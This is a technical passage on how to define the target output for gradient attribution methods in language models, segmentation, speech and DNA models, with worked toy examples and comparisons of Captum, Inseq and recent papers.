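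Captum's gradient class for language models uses the sum, so with Integrated Gradients the token scores still add up to the change in the target. Inseq takes the norm and rescales each column to add up to 1. It took the sum until version 0.3.3. The release notes for that version, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, cite the good results that Bastings and colleagues had with norms.

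Norms are never negative, so in the off-by-one example the score of −2 for "barks" would become positive, and the most obvious sign of the mistake would disappear. Rescaling also hides the size of the gradient, because every token's column adds up to 1, even if the token's probability hardly responds to any input.

### Models with a separate source text

In many translation models, an encoder processes the source text, and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's results and the translation so far. The causal mask applies only to the decoder, so every source token can get a score for every output token.

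The decoder's input starts with a marker at index 0, and the output there predicts the first token of the translation. If the translated tokens are numbered from 0, without the marker, the prediction for token i is therefore at output position i. This numbering already accounts for the one-position shift, so subtracting 1 again would select the prediction for the previous token.

A translation model predicts each output token from the source and the translation so far. By default, Inseq scores only the source. According to the documentation in Inseq's code, such an attribution "does not correctly reflect the overall input importance", because it leaves out part of the input. Setting `attribute_target` to true also scores the translation so far.

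Rescaling makes the omission hard to see. If two source words have scores of 0.1 each and the earlier translation has 0.8, a map of the source alone shows 0.5 for each source word. The map would look the same if the earlier translation had no influence. In Yin and Neubig's example, a map of the English source could not have shown the French words that explained the choice of "il" over "elle".

### What to do with the words already written

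Left-to-right models have no separate source, but the user faces the same choice between the prompt and the answer so far. To explain "loudly" in the toy example, the user has to decide how to treat "barks", which the model generated.

One option is to treat "barks" as a feature like the others. With a baseline in which all three words are absent, the scores for "The", "dog" and "barks" are 0, 1 and 3. They add up to 4, the logit of "loudly". These scores explain the prediction of "loudly" in terms of the whole text.

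Another option is to leave "barks" in place and score only the prompt. The baseline then contains "barks" alone, which already gives "loudly" a logit of 3. The scores for "The" and "dog" are 0 and 1, which add up to the remaining 1. These scores measure how much each part of the prompt raised the logit of "loudly", given that the model had already written "barks".

The scores for "The" and "dog" are the same in both cases only because the toy model is linear. In a real model, the effect of "dog" would usually depend on whether "barks" was present. If a user computes scores for all the words and then deletes the answer's scores, the remaining scores still come from the first comparison but no longer add up to its total.

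Captum and Inseq treat the earlier answer tokens differently. Captum's gradient class appends them inside the function it explains. With Integrated Gradients, the same answer tokens follow both the actual prompt and the baseline prompt, and they stay fixed along the whole path. With gradient times input, the class computes scores for these tokens but discards those scores. For left-to-right models, Inseq treats the prompt and the answer so far as one text, scores all of it, and replaces nearly all of it in the baseline. Integrated Gradients can therefore measure different things in the two libraries, even for the same predicted token.

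Neither option measures the prompt's influence through the earlier words of the answer. The word "dog" was the main reason for "barks", and "barks" was the main reason for "loudly", but "dog" gets only 1, for its direct effect on "loudly". If the user deleted "dog" and generated a new answer, the toy model would continue "The" with "dog barks", so the second word would be "barks" instead of "loudly". A gradient can't capture this change because the chosen token jumps from one word to another. To measure it, the user would have to change the prompt, generate again and compare the answers.

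A user who can change only the prompt can reasonably hold the earlier part of the answer fixed and score only the prompt tokens. Scoring the earlier answer tokens as well is more informative when the chosen token comes late in a long reply or ends a set phrase such as "think outside the box", where most of the evidence for the last word is in the words just before it.

### Which token to explain

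#### Words made of several tokens

A token can be a piece of a word. Inseq's tutorial gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "helpless" into "hel" and "pless", and "helpful" into "hel", "pf" and "ul". Explaining the first token shows only why the model wrote "hel", which begins both words. The two words diverge at the second token, which is "pless" or "pf". By then "hel" is already part of the text, and it may get a high attribution score because "pless" rarely follows anything else.

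The tutorial calls contrasts between words of different lengths an open research question. For this pair, the contrast is still well defined at the first token where they differ, because the text before it is identical. Explaining the whole word requires a target that combines its tokens.

Spaces cause a related mistake, because most tokenizers have different tokens for a word with and without a space before it. If the user looks up "barks" by itself, the index may be for the version without the space, which the model would hardly ever write after "dog". The safest source for the index is the tokenized answer.

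#### Sampled tokens

Chatbots often draw the next token at random according to its probability, so the token in the answer may not be the most probable one. A program that explains the highest-scoring token at each position would then explain tokens that aren't in the answer. When the user supplies no answer to explain, Captum generates one without sampling, up to 25 tokens long, which avoids this problem.

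In the toy model, "loudly" has a probability of 0.045 after "The dog", so sampling would occasionally produce it there. The logit map gives "The" a score of 0 and "dog" a score of 1. The log-probability map gives them −0.98 and −1.68, because both words raise the logits of other tokens more. Those negative scores are correct, because the text made "loudly" unlikely. If the model still produces "loudly", that is due to the random draw, which no attribution to the input can explain.

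Sampling settings can also change the probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 before the softmax raises the probability of "loudly" from 0.045 to 0.141. SemanticDiff's *ENH* records a change to Transformers, a widely used library of language models, that lets its generation function return the raw logits. The scores that the function otherwise returns include the effects of any sampling settings. The raw logits are the right choice for explaining the model, because the processed scores also depend on those settings.

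#### The token produced and the correct token

The user can explain either the wrong token or the correct one, as with a misclassified image. At the first wrong token, both targets come from the same row of the output because the text before them is the same.

After that point the texts differ. Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* compares two Italian translations of "I said hi to the manager", one with the masculine article "il" and one with the feminine "la". At the article, the target is the probability of "il" minus the probability of "la", and the English word "manager" influenced this difference most. At the next token, the target is the probability of "manager" after "il" minus its probability after "la". This second difference measures how the article affects a word that both translations share, and in this example it was close to zero.

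Supplying a whole correct answer adds another problem, because the model might never have written the text before the later tokens. The map for one of those tokens then explains how the model scores it in an unfamiliar context, so Inseq's documentation advises caution with such answers.

### How the software defines each step's target

Captum, Inseq and Grad-ELLM, a method from 2026, all explain the next token given the prompt and the earlier answer, but they use different scores:

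| | Captum, gradient class | Inseq | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for each token | Log-probability | Probability, unless the user chooses another | Logit |
| Gradient with respect to | Token embeddings | Token embeddings, for standard gradient methods | Attention outputs |
| Reduction to one score | Sum | L2 norm, rescaled | Weighted sum, with negative results set to zero, then rescaled |

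*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) introduced Captum 0.7, which added classes for language models. The gradient class offers only the log-probability as the output to explain. A second class, for methods that remove or replace parts of the prompt, also offers the probability. This class can run the model token by token, as in real generation, or on the whole text at once. According to Captum's documentation, the single run is faster but may give slightly different logits.

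Inseq offers the widest choice of outputs to explain, including the logit, the log-probability, the cross-entropy and contrasts between two tokens. It also offers the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. To explain the entropy, the user chooses a position but no token, and the resulting map shows which inputs made the model certain or uncertain there.

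Inseq's default is common, but its tutorial justifies it with the incorrect claim that going from logits to probabilities "doesn't affect the attribution scores". A token's softmax probability also depends on the logits of rival tokens, so the scores can change. For example, when the target is the logit of "barks" at position 1, "The" gets 25% of the total score and "dog" gets 75%. Using the probability as the target changes the shares to 5% and 95%, because "The" also raises the logit of a rival word, "dog".

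#### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, designed Grad-ELLM for left-to-right models. In an attention layer, each position combines value vectors from the tokens available to it. Grad-ELLM takes the gradient of the next token's logit l with respect to the attention output o at the last position, and uses it to weight the value vectors:

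H(i) = ReLU(Σ_c ∂l/∂o(c) · λ(i) · v(i, c))

Here c indexes the entries of the vectors, v(i, c) is entry c of token i's value vector, and λ(i) is a weight for how well token i's key matches the last position's query. The real attention weights tend to concentrate on a few tokens, so Huang and Chan use a smoother version. They then combine the scores from several layers.

A term added equally to every token's logit could change the scores, as with other logit maps. The scores also apply to positions more than to words. After the first layer, the vector at a token's position contains information from earlier tokens, so a high score for "dog" could partly reflect the words before it.

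Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with about 7 billion. For one measure, they removed tokens at random, with high-scoring tokens more likely to be removed, and recorded how far the next-token probabilities moved. They kept the expected share of removed tokens the same for every method to make the comparison fair. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, 0.919 on one and 0.520 on the other, compared with 0.887 and 0.517 for DeepLIFT. Random scores reached 0.779 and 0.499, better than some of the real methods. On a second measure, which keeps the high-scoring tokens instead, no method was clearly best.

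This is weak evidence about explanations of a chosen token. The measure counts changes in probability across the whole vocabulary, so a map can score well by highlighting words that affect other tokens. Huang and Chan also ran the competing methods through Inseq, mostly with its default settings, so the gradient methods among them probably explained the probability, while Grad-ELLM explained the logit. That difference could account for part of Grad-ELLM's small lead over DeepLIFT.

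## Combining many outputs into one target

A chatbot's answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and an image segmentation model gives every pixel its own class scores. To explain a whole answer or image region, a user needs to combine these outputs into a single number to differentiate. How they combine them determines which outputs the attribution map mostly explains.

### The log-probability of an answer

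A left-to-right language model gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt x and the earlier tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of an answer y with n tokens is the product

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

∇ log P(y | x) = Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

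The gradient map for the whole answer is the sum of the maps for its tokens. If the answer stays fixed, one backward pass from the summed log-probability computes this map without a separate pass for each token.

*ABLE* (2026) compares language models by their attributions. For multiple-choice questions, it applies gradient times input to the total log-probability of each option, so every question token gets one score per option, however many tokens the option has.

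The toy language model from the previous section shows how one token can dominate the sum. Suppose sampling continues "The dog" with "loudly barks" and a full stop:

| Answer token | Probability | Log-probability | Score of "The" | Score of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loudly | 0.045 | −3.111 | −0.984 | −1.684 |
| barks | 0.704 | −0.351 | 0.226 | 0.921 |
| full stop | 0.810 | −0.211 | −0.190 | −0.329 |
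| Whole answer | 0.025 | −3.673 | −0.948 | −1.092 |

The word "dog" strongly supports "barks", but its total score is negative because it makes "loudly" an unlikely first word. Each token's gradient includes the factor 1 − p, which is 0.955 for "loudly", 0.296 for "barks" and 0.190 for the full stop, so the least likely token gets the most weight.

In a long answer, the model often gives most tokens a probability near 1, so the map mainly explains the few places where other tokens were also likely. This suits a question about the wording of the whole answer. For a question about one fact, the sum should cover only the tokens that state it. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a target that can cover either the full response or a chosen span.

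### Other ways to combine the tokens

The same answer gives different scores under other targets:

| Target | Value | The | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −3.673 | −0.948 | −1.092 |
| Mean log-probability | −1.224 | −0.316 | −0.364 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.025 | −0.024 | −0.028 |
| Sum of probabilities | 1.558 | −0.039 | 0.307 |
| Sum of logits | 9 | 1 | 4 |

The first three rows differ only in scale, but the product can be too small to store. If 500 tokens have a probability of 0.8 each, their product is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹, which a computer rounds to zero in single precision. Their summed log-probability is about −112, which can be stored normally. With Integrated Gradients, the product can also give a different map, because the factor P changes along the path.

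Summing the probabilities reverses the sign for "dog". Each token's gradient is now multiplied by that token's probability, so "loudly" contributes almost nothing and "barks" dominates. The sum is the average number of tokens the model would get right if it drew each one with the correct earlier tokens in place, not the probability of any answer.

The sum omits the logits of competing tokens, so both words seem to support an answer that they make unlikely. The sum also includes any term shared by all the logits, and such a term can be added at every position.

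### Answers of different lengths

Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens only rescales the map of a single answer. It matters when a user averages maps over several answers, because long answers tend to have larger summed gradients.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use both the mean and the full log-probability of a response. They study models that reason about images, with an attribution method based on attention instead of gradients. They test an attribution map by deleting input tokens and tracking the exponentiated mean log-probability of the original response. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.294 in the toy example, and it does not shrink toward zero just because a response is long. They use the drop in the full log-probability to estimate how much the image and the text each contribute.

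Averaging token log-probabilities can cause problems when contrasting answers of different lengths. In the earlier example, "helpless" (two tokens) and "helpful" (three) both begin with the token "hel". If the target is the difference between their summed log-probabilities, the term for "hel" cancels, leaving only the tokens that distinguish the words. With means, "hel" has a weight of 1/2 in one word and 1/3 in the other, so a sixth of its log-probability stays in the target.

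Some systems rank candidate answers by mean log-probability to avoid favouring short ones. An explanation of why such a system chose one answer over another should target the difference between their means, because it ranked them by those means.

### Adding scores after attribution

A user can also compute one map per token, inspect the maps individually, and then add them. For plain gradients and gradient times input, this gives the same result as differentiating the summed log-probability. The same holds for Integrated Gradients if every token's map uses the same baseline and path, as in Captum's gradient class. For left-to-right models, Inseq also varies the earlier answer tokens, so its combined scores include the influence of those tokens on later ones.

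Scores can't be added correctly once a method has discarded their signs. The three scores of "dog" are −1.684, 0.921 and −0.329. Their absolute values add up to 2.933, while the absolute value of their sum is 1.092. For "The", the corresponding results are 1.400 and 0.948. Adding absolute values therefore makes "dog" look more than twice as influential as "The", although its net effect on the answer's log-probability is only 15% larger. A user who wants a norm should add the gradients before taking it.

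The same applies to sums over input tokens. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces answers back to passages in a long context, describes a gradient method that takes the norm of each token's gradient and adds the norms within a passage. A passage can score highly just because it is long, and tokens that support the output can't offset tokens that oppose it. *TracLLM* reports that the method performed poorly in its experiments and attributes this to noisy gradients.

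Grad-ELLM, from Huang and Chan, is one of several recent methods for language models whose attribution scores can't be negative, so combining its maps for the generated tokens doesn't explain the answer's log-probability. To test longer answers, Huang and Chan evaluated every fifth token and averaged the results. On the measure where Grad-ELLM had the best overall average, it did worse than gradient times input on questions about stories, with 0.649 against 0.749 on one model and 0.593 against 0.612 on the other. It did better on biographies, with 0.797 against 0.740 and 0.645 against 0.482.

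Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use second derivatives of the log-probability in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* to detect influences that the gradient misses when it is zero. The second derivatives of a summed log-probability also add up over tokens, but HETA's scores don't add up because the method takes the absolute size of those derivatives. In their own benchmark of 2,000 paragraphs, they avoided this problem by explaining only the first token of each answer.

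That benchmark is also hard to interpret because of how it is scored. It subtracts the share of attribution on an irrelevant passage from the share on the relevant one. If the scores are non-negative and sum to 1, the result can't exceed 1, yet Pramanik and colleagues report between 4.25 and 5.10 for their method. I wouldn't rely on the comparison without an explanation of those values.

### Why the training loss explains something else

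A language model's training loss is usually an average over many positions. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, give the standard form for a text of T tokens:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, q)

Here q is the question and oₜ is the token at position t. Differentiating L explains how predictable the whole text is. If the text includes the prompt, L also covers the model's predictions of the prompt's tokens.

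Take "The dog barks loudly" in the toy model, with "The dog" as the prompt. The loss covers the predictions of "dog", "barks" and "loudly". The target in the first row below is minus the loss, so positive scores mean support:

| Target | The | dog |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the loss over the whole text | 0.127 | 0.073 |
| Log-probability of the answer, "barks loudly" | −0.174 | 0.218 |
| Log-probability of "barks" | 0.016 | 0.316 |

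When the target is the loss, "The" gets the highest score, mainly because it makes "dog" predictable. But "dog" is part of the prompt, not the answer being explained. When the target is only the answer, "barks loudly", "The" counts slightly against it and "dog" supports it.

Many training scripts leave the prompt out of the loss. The loss is then the negative mean log-probability of the answer's tokens, and its attribution map differs from the map for the summed log-probability only in sign and scale. The map still doesn't explain any single token in the answer.

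### Long answers and reasoning traces

Reasoning models generate intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, before the final answer. The user can explain the whole response or only the final answer.

#### Explaining the whole response

Liang and colleagues use the whole response as the target. They run the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the words being studied, keeping the response the same. For each run, they sum the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. They then divide the difference between the two sums among the replaced words as attributions.

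Like DeepLIFT, their method uses average slopes between two runs instead of gradients, but it adds rules for operations that DeepLIFT handles badly. When two changing quantities multiply each other, as attention weights and values do, each gets half of the joint effect. For a softmax, the rule weights each output by the logarithmic mean of its probabilities in the two runs, (p₁ − p₀) / (log p₁ − log p₀), divided by the sum of these means.

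In the three-class model, with a baseline of zeros, applying the softmax rule by hand to the log-probability of cat gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients to three decimals. The rule does not need the many steps along the path that Integrated Gradients uses.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on 1,243 examples with the language model Qwen3-8B. The table compares it with an earlier method that traces importance back through the generated tokens. The deletion score measures how likely the response remains as the highest-ranked words are removed, so lower is better. Recall is the share of known evidence that the map ranks highly. For HotpotQA, it is instead the share of questions for which the map finds every supporting fact.

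| Task | Deletion, earlier method | Deletion, DeltaTrace | Recall, earlier method | Recall, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve values for 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46.3% | 67.2% |
| Retrieve values for 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.033 | 0.028 | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. The deletion test favours DeltaTrace because it hides words with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses and rescores the same response that DeltaTrace explains. Recall is more independent evidence, and DeltaTrace had the best recall on all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. On HotpotQA, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers had slightly better recall, at 87.5%. The methods differ in more than their targets,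 so the results don't show how much using the summed log-probability as the target helps.

#### Explaining only the final answer

A map for only the end of a response misses the prompt's influence through the earlier text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object to adding up per-token maps for this reason. They first compute how much each generated token depends on every earlier token, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. They then pass the shares back through the generated tokens to the prompt. With the shares in a matrix A, and I the identity matrix, the total influence along all paths is

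A(I − A)⁻¹

In the toy model, the attribution scores for the logit of "loudly" after "The dog barks" are 0 for "The", 1 for "dog" and 3 for "barks", which gives shares of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. For the logit of "barks", the shares are 0.25 for "The" and 0.75 for "dog". Dividing the 0.75 share of "barks" between the two earlier words in these proportions gives "dog" a total of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.81 and "The" a total of 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19.

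Walker and Ewetz say that using the ordinary sum means assuming that all generated tokens contribute equally. I think this criticism is unfair, because the sum is the exact gradient of a fixed answer's log-probability. When the target is the full response, the sum also includes the reasons for "barks", because the log-probability of "barks" is one of its terms. Their criticism is strongest when the target is a short conclusion after long reasoning.

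They tested the graph with five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. On multi-step questions, it improved the deletion score of Integrated Gradients from 0.474 to 0.412 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.395 to 0.361 for Qwen3 8B. Another test measured how evenly a map covered the sentences needed to solve a mathematics problem. With Integrated Gradients, the graph improved this result on two of the four models and slightly worsened it on the other two.

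The drawback is that the scores no longer add up to a change in log-probability, and evidence against the answer is lost. The shares also don't show what the model would have written for a different prompt.

Yuan and colleagues also add up the attributions along all paths through the reasoning. In one of their examples, the image region showing an officer's cap ranked 164th out of 176 by direct attribution and second by the sum over all paths.

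#### Attributing the answer to the reasoning

The user can also treat the reasoning as the input and ask which parts of it led to the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) calls this thought attribution.

Wang and colleagues used Integrated Gradients for it, with padding as the baseline and 50 steps. They split each reasoning trace at phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" and computed two numbers for each segment of N tokens:

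Strength = Σ |IG| / √N

Consistency = |Σ IG| / Σ |IG|

IG is a token's signed score for the correct final answer. If a segment's token scores are 2, −1, 1 and −2, its strength is 6 / 2 = 3 and its consistency is 0. A plain sum of 0 would make this segment appear to have no effect. Wang and colleagues want to keep such segments because exploring a wrong idea can be a useful part of reasoning.

The square root only partly corrects for length. If all tokens have scores of the same size, a segment four times as long is still twice as strong.

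On average, 30–40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. Wang and colleagues then trained models only on the segments with high strength and without extreme consistency. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way had an average accuracy of 46.9%, compared with 44.8% after training on full traces, and its outputs were 18% shorter. When the model sampled its answers, the gain was smaller, from 50.9% to 51.7%. Selecting single tokens by absolute score gave 46.1%, compared with 45.2% for signed scores.

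These results show that the scores help choose training data, but they are weaker evidence that the scores explain the answers correctly. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they differentiated a probability or a log-probability, although the choice can change the Integrated Gradients scores. Computing the scores for 817 problems took about 7 GPU-hours, almost as long as the 8 needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on them.

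#### Scores in perturbation methods

Methods that delete or replace text also need a single number, and most of them use the same ones. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between the response's summed log-probabilities with and without a prompt token. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the mean log-probability of the response. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, relate each part of a reasoning trace to the log-probability of the parts after it.

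### Regions of an image

A segmentation model returns a logit for every class at every pixel. To explain why it labelled a region R as class c, a user can add up the class's logits over the region:

S = Σ z(c, i), with i running over the pixels in R

According to the PyTorch forum thread *Semantic Segmentation with Captum, Feature Ablation*, Captum's tutorial sums a class's scores over the pixels that the model assigns to that class. The original poster asks why the tutorial doesn't apply a softmax first, but nobody replied.

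One reason is that probabilities saturate. The model is often almost certain about pixels in the middle of an object, so the gradients of their probabilities are close to zero, and a sum of probabilities would mainly explain the uncertain pixels along the edge. Summing one class's logits avoids this, but it leaves out the rival classes and keeps any term that the classes share. Summing the difference between two classes' logits over the region would solve both problems.

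The user should choose the region once, on the original image, and keep it fixed. Suppose three pixels have dog logits of 5, 4 and −1, and the only other class, background, has a logit of −2 at each pixel. All three pixels count as dog, and the target, the sum of their dog logits, is 8. Deleting part of the image lowers the third dog logit to −3. With a fixed region, the target falls to 6, which shows that the deleted part supported "dog". If the program selects the region again after the deletion, the third pixel drops out and the target rises to 9.

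Path methods have a related problem, because the target jumps whenever a pixel enters or leaves the region, and gradients don't capture jumps. For example, one pixel's dog logit might rise steadily from 0 to 4 along the path while its background logit stays at 2. If the program reselects the region at each step, the pixel joins halfway. The target goes from 0 to 4, but the attributions add up to only 2, an error the convergence delta would reveal. With a fixed region that includes the pixel, the attributions add up to 4.

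### Transcripts with many alignments

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) trains speech recognisers on recordings whose transcripts don't record when each sound occurs. For each short stretch of audio, called a frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank. To produce a transcript, the software merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks, so many different sequences of frame labels, or alignments, give the same text. The probability of a transcript y is the sum over all of its alignments a:

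P(y | x) = Σₐ Πₜ pₜ(aₜ)

Take two frames in which the letter "a" has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, with the rest going to the blank. Three alignments give the transcript "a":

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | blank | 0.54 |
| a | a | 0.36 |
| blank | a | 0.04 |

The transcript's probability is 0.94. The gradient of its logarithm is the average of the gradients of the three alignments' log-probabilities, weighted by each alignment's share of the 0.94.

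Explaining only the most probable alignment can give the wrong sign. That alignment has a blank in the second frame, so raising the logit of "a" there lowers the alignment's log-probability, with a slope of −0.4. The slope for the transcript's log-probability is +0.026, because a second "a" merges with the first and leaves the transcript unchanged.

In another forum thread, *Captum usage with CTC loss function*, a user has a network with 420 output positions and 5 classes and can't find a suitable value for Captum's `target` argument. The user wants to explain the most probable class at each position, which would give 420 separate maps, many possibly for blanks. To explain the transcript instead, the user could wrap the model in a function that returns log P(y | x), the negative of the CTC loss, for a fixed transcript y. To explain why the model chose one transcript over another, the function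 could return the difference between their log-probabilities.

Many reasoning traces can lead a reasoning model to the same final answer, just as many CTC alignments can produce the same output sequence. CTC software can sum the probabilities of all the alignments efficiently, but there are far too many reasoning traces to sum over, so attribution methods usually explain the answer given a single trace.

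### Profiles along DNA

BPNet is a neural network that predicts where a protein binds along a DNA sequence. It computes one logit for each position, and a softmax over the positions gives the shape of the predicted profile. Another output predicts the total signal, so a user can explain how strongly the protein binds separately from where it binds.

No single position represents the profile, so the usual target weights each position's logit by its probability:

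S = Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ, with every pᵢ held constant

The gradient is then Σᵢ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, which gives the most weight to the positions where the model predicts binding. Suppose three positions have logits of 4, 3 and 1. If the weights pᵢ are held constant, the slopes of S with respect to the logits are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If the program also differentiates through the probabilities, the slopes become 0.963, 0.095 and −0.057. These slopes include the increase in S from sharpening the peak, so evidence for binding at the third position gets a negative score.

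With Integrated Gradients, the weights should come from the actual sequence and stay the same along the whole path. If the program recomputes them at each step without differentiating through them, the attributions add up to the change in log Σ exp(z) instead of the change in S.

A term shared by the logits at all positions can change the attribution map without changing the predicted profile, even when the weights are held constant. Subtracting the average logit from the logit at every position before computing S removes this term, as Kundaje Lab suggests for DeepLIFT.

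## Checking that the target is the intended prediction

Attribution code can run without an error and still explain the wrong number. It may add several outputs together, pick the wrong class, or switch classes partway along a path. A few short checks catch most of these mistakes, and the first is to look at the shape of the output.

### One number per example

After the user has selected a target, a batch of 32 images should leave 32 numbers. If more remain, some functions stop with an error and others add the numbers up:

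| Function | Response to several outputs |
|---|---|
| `compute_gradients` in Captum | Error if the first example has more than one output |
| `backward` in PyTorch | Error, unless the user supplies a weight for each output |
| `torch.autograd.grad` in PyTorch, given a list of single numbers | Silent sum |
| `tape.gradient` in TensorFlow | Silent sum |
| `jax.grad` in JAX | Error |

TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* gives an example with two outputs, x² and 1/x. At x = 2, their gradients are 4 and −0.25. Requesting the gradient of both outputs together returns the sum, 3.75, with no warning.

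JAX is the strictest because the function must return a bare number, and even a list with one entry fails. The documentation of BrainPy, a library built on JAX, shows the error message "Gradient only defined for scalar-output functions."

In PyTorch, the corresponding error message is "grad can be implicitly created only for scalar outputs". According to PyTorch's *torch.autograd.backward*, the user can avoid this error by supplying a weight for each output. Setting every weight to one, the obvious choice, produces the sum that the error was meant to prevent. The related function, *torch.autograd.grad*, returns the sum of the gradients when it receives several outputs.

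Captum's check can miss an omitted target because it counts only the first example's outputs, as the code reproduced in Lightrun's *pytorch captum running backward on a loss function which contain explanation* shows. Suppose a model drops the batch dimension for a single image and returns three class scores as a one-dimensional tensor. That output has the same shape as one score for each of three images. If the user gives no target, the check passes and PyTorch sums over the three classes.

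A sum can also build up over several calls, because `backward` adds each new gradient to the one already stored for the input. If a user explains the cat logit and then the dog logit without clearing the stored gradient, the second map is (6, 1, 0) instead of (3, 0, 0).

### Sums over a batch

Adding up the outputs of different examples is usually harmless, and most attribution software does it to save time. Let S₁ and S₂ be the targets for two images. If S₂ doesn't depend on the first image, then

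∂(S₁ + S₂)/∂x₁ = ∂S₁/∂x₁

so one backward pass gives each image its own map.

Batch normalisation breaks this independence during training. The layer subtracts the average activation over the batch and divides by the standard deviation, so each image affects the outputs of the others. If the layer only subtracted the average, activations of 3 and 1 for two images would become 1 and −1. Raising the first activation to 3.1 would change the outputs to 1.05 and −1.05. The first output rises, but the sum stays at 0, so the gradient of the sum is zero for both images. The same thing happens with full batch normalisation whenever only linear layers follow.

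TensorFlow's *Advanced automatic differentiation* shows this problem in a function that computes separate gradients for each example. With batch normalisation in training mode, the function still returns an array of the expected shape, but the contents have "an unclear meaning".

Putting the model in inference mode fixes this, because the layer then uses averages stored during training. Some recurrent networks then fail on a GPU with an error that the backward pass works only in training mode. Captum's advice is to turn off the cuDNN library, which lets the user keep the model in inference mode. To test for dependence between examples, the user can explain one image alone and again in a batch. The two maps should match apart from rounding.

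### Sums over classes

Adding up the classes of one example is an error, because the result no longer refers to any prediction. What the map shows depends on which outputs went into the sum:

| Sum over cat, dog and car | Value | Fur | Whiskers | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probabilities | −5.047 | −2.68 | −1.12 | 0.89 |
| Logits | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so their sum has a gradient of zero. The computed gradient may contain tiny rounding errors instead of exact zeros, and a plotting program that rescales each map will display those errors as a heatmap of noise.

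The mistakes in the other two rows are harder to spot. The sum of the logits is three times their average, and the average has no effect on the probabilities. The sum of the log-probabilities weights the car, which has a probability of 0.035, as heavily as the cat, so fur and whiskers both seem to count against the prediction.

A blank map has other possible causes. In the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam*, a user's Grad-CAM map was zero everywhere. A respondent suggested that most of the gradients may have been negative, perhaps because the output was saturated, and recommended inspecting the gradients and the activations separately. TensorFlow returns `None` when the target has no differentiable connection to the input, for example because the user selected a class index instead of a score. An optional setting replaces `None` with zeros, so the same mistake produces a blank map and is harder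 to notice.

### The name and score of the target

The next check is to print the selected class by name, with its score and the scores of the top few classes. For the running example, the line might read "cat, probability 0.705, rank 1 of 3". This catches a wrong index, which the software generally can't. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients* rejects a negative index or one beyond the last class, but accepts any other.

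The target needs to be checked for every example in a batch, because Captum applies a single index to the whole batch. If class 0 is "cat" and the batch contains pictures of a cat, a dog and a car, `target=0` explains the "cat" output for all three. A list of indices sets the class for each picture separately.

The score also helps identify the kind of output. A value below 0 or above 1 can't be a probability. A value between 0 and 1 could still be a logit, so the user should check whether the scores of all the classes add up to 1.

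For a language model, the printout should include the decoded token with any leading space, and the output position, which is one before the token's own position. If nothing else has changed, the probability should match the one the model returned when it generated the token.

### One class along the whole path

The most probable class may change between the baseline and the input, so a path method needs one fixed class, chosen at the actual input. Captum uses the chosen class index at every step. Seldon's library also accepts a rule, such as "the highest-scoring class", but applies it only to the actual input.

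The code in a tutorial on the site Wombatech instead finds the most probable class again at every step. If we add a constant of 0.5 to the dog logit in the three-class model and start from a baseline of zeros, the cat logit is 4α and the dog logit is 3α + 0.5, where α is the fraction of the path covered. The most probable class is dog for the first half of the path and cat for the second.

| Class explained | Fur | Whiskers | Background | Total |
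|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat at every step | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Dog at every step | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Highest-scoring class at each step | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The last row mixes half an explanation of "dog" with half an explanation of "cat", and whiskers lose half their score. Completeness also fails, because the cat logit rises by 4 but the scores add up to 3.5.

But 3.5 is also the rise in the highest logit, from dog's 0.5 at the baseline to cat's 4 at the input. If the program looks up the highest logit again when it computes the convergence delta, the delta is zero and the mistake goes unnoticed. The total should be the change in a single class's logit between the baseline and the input.

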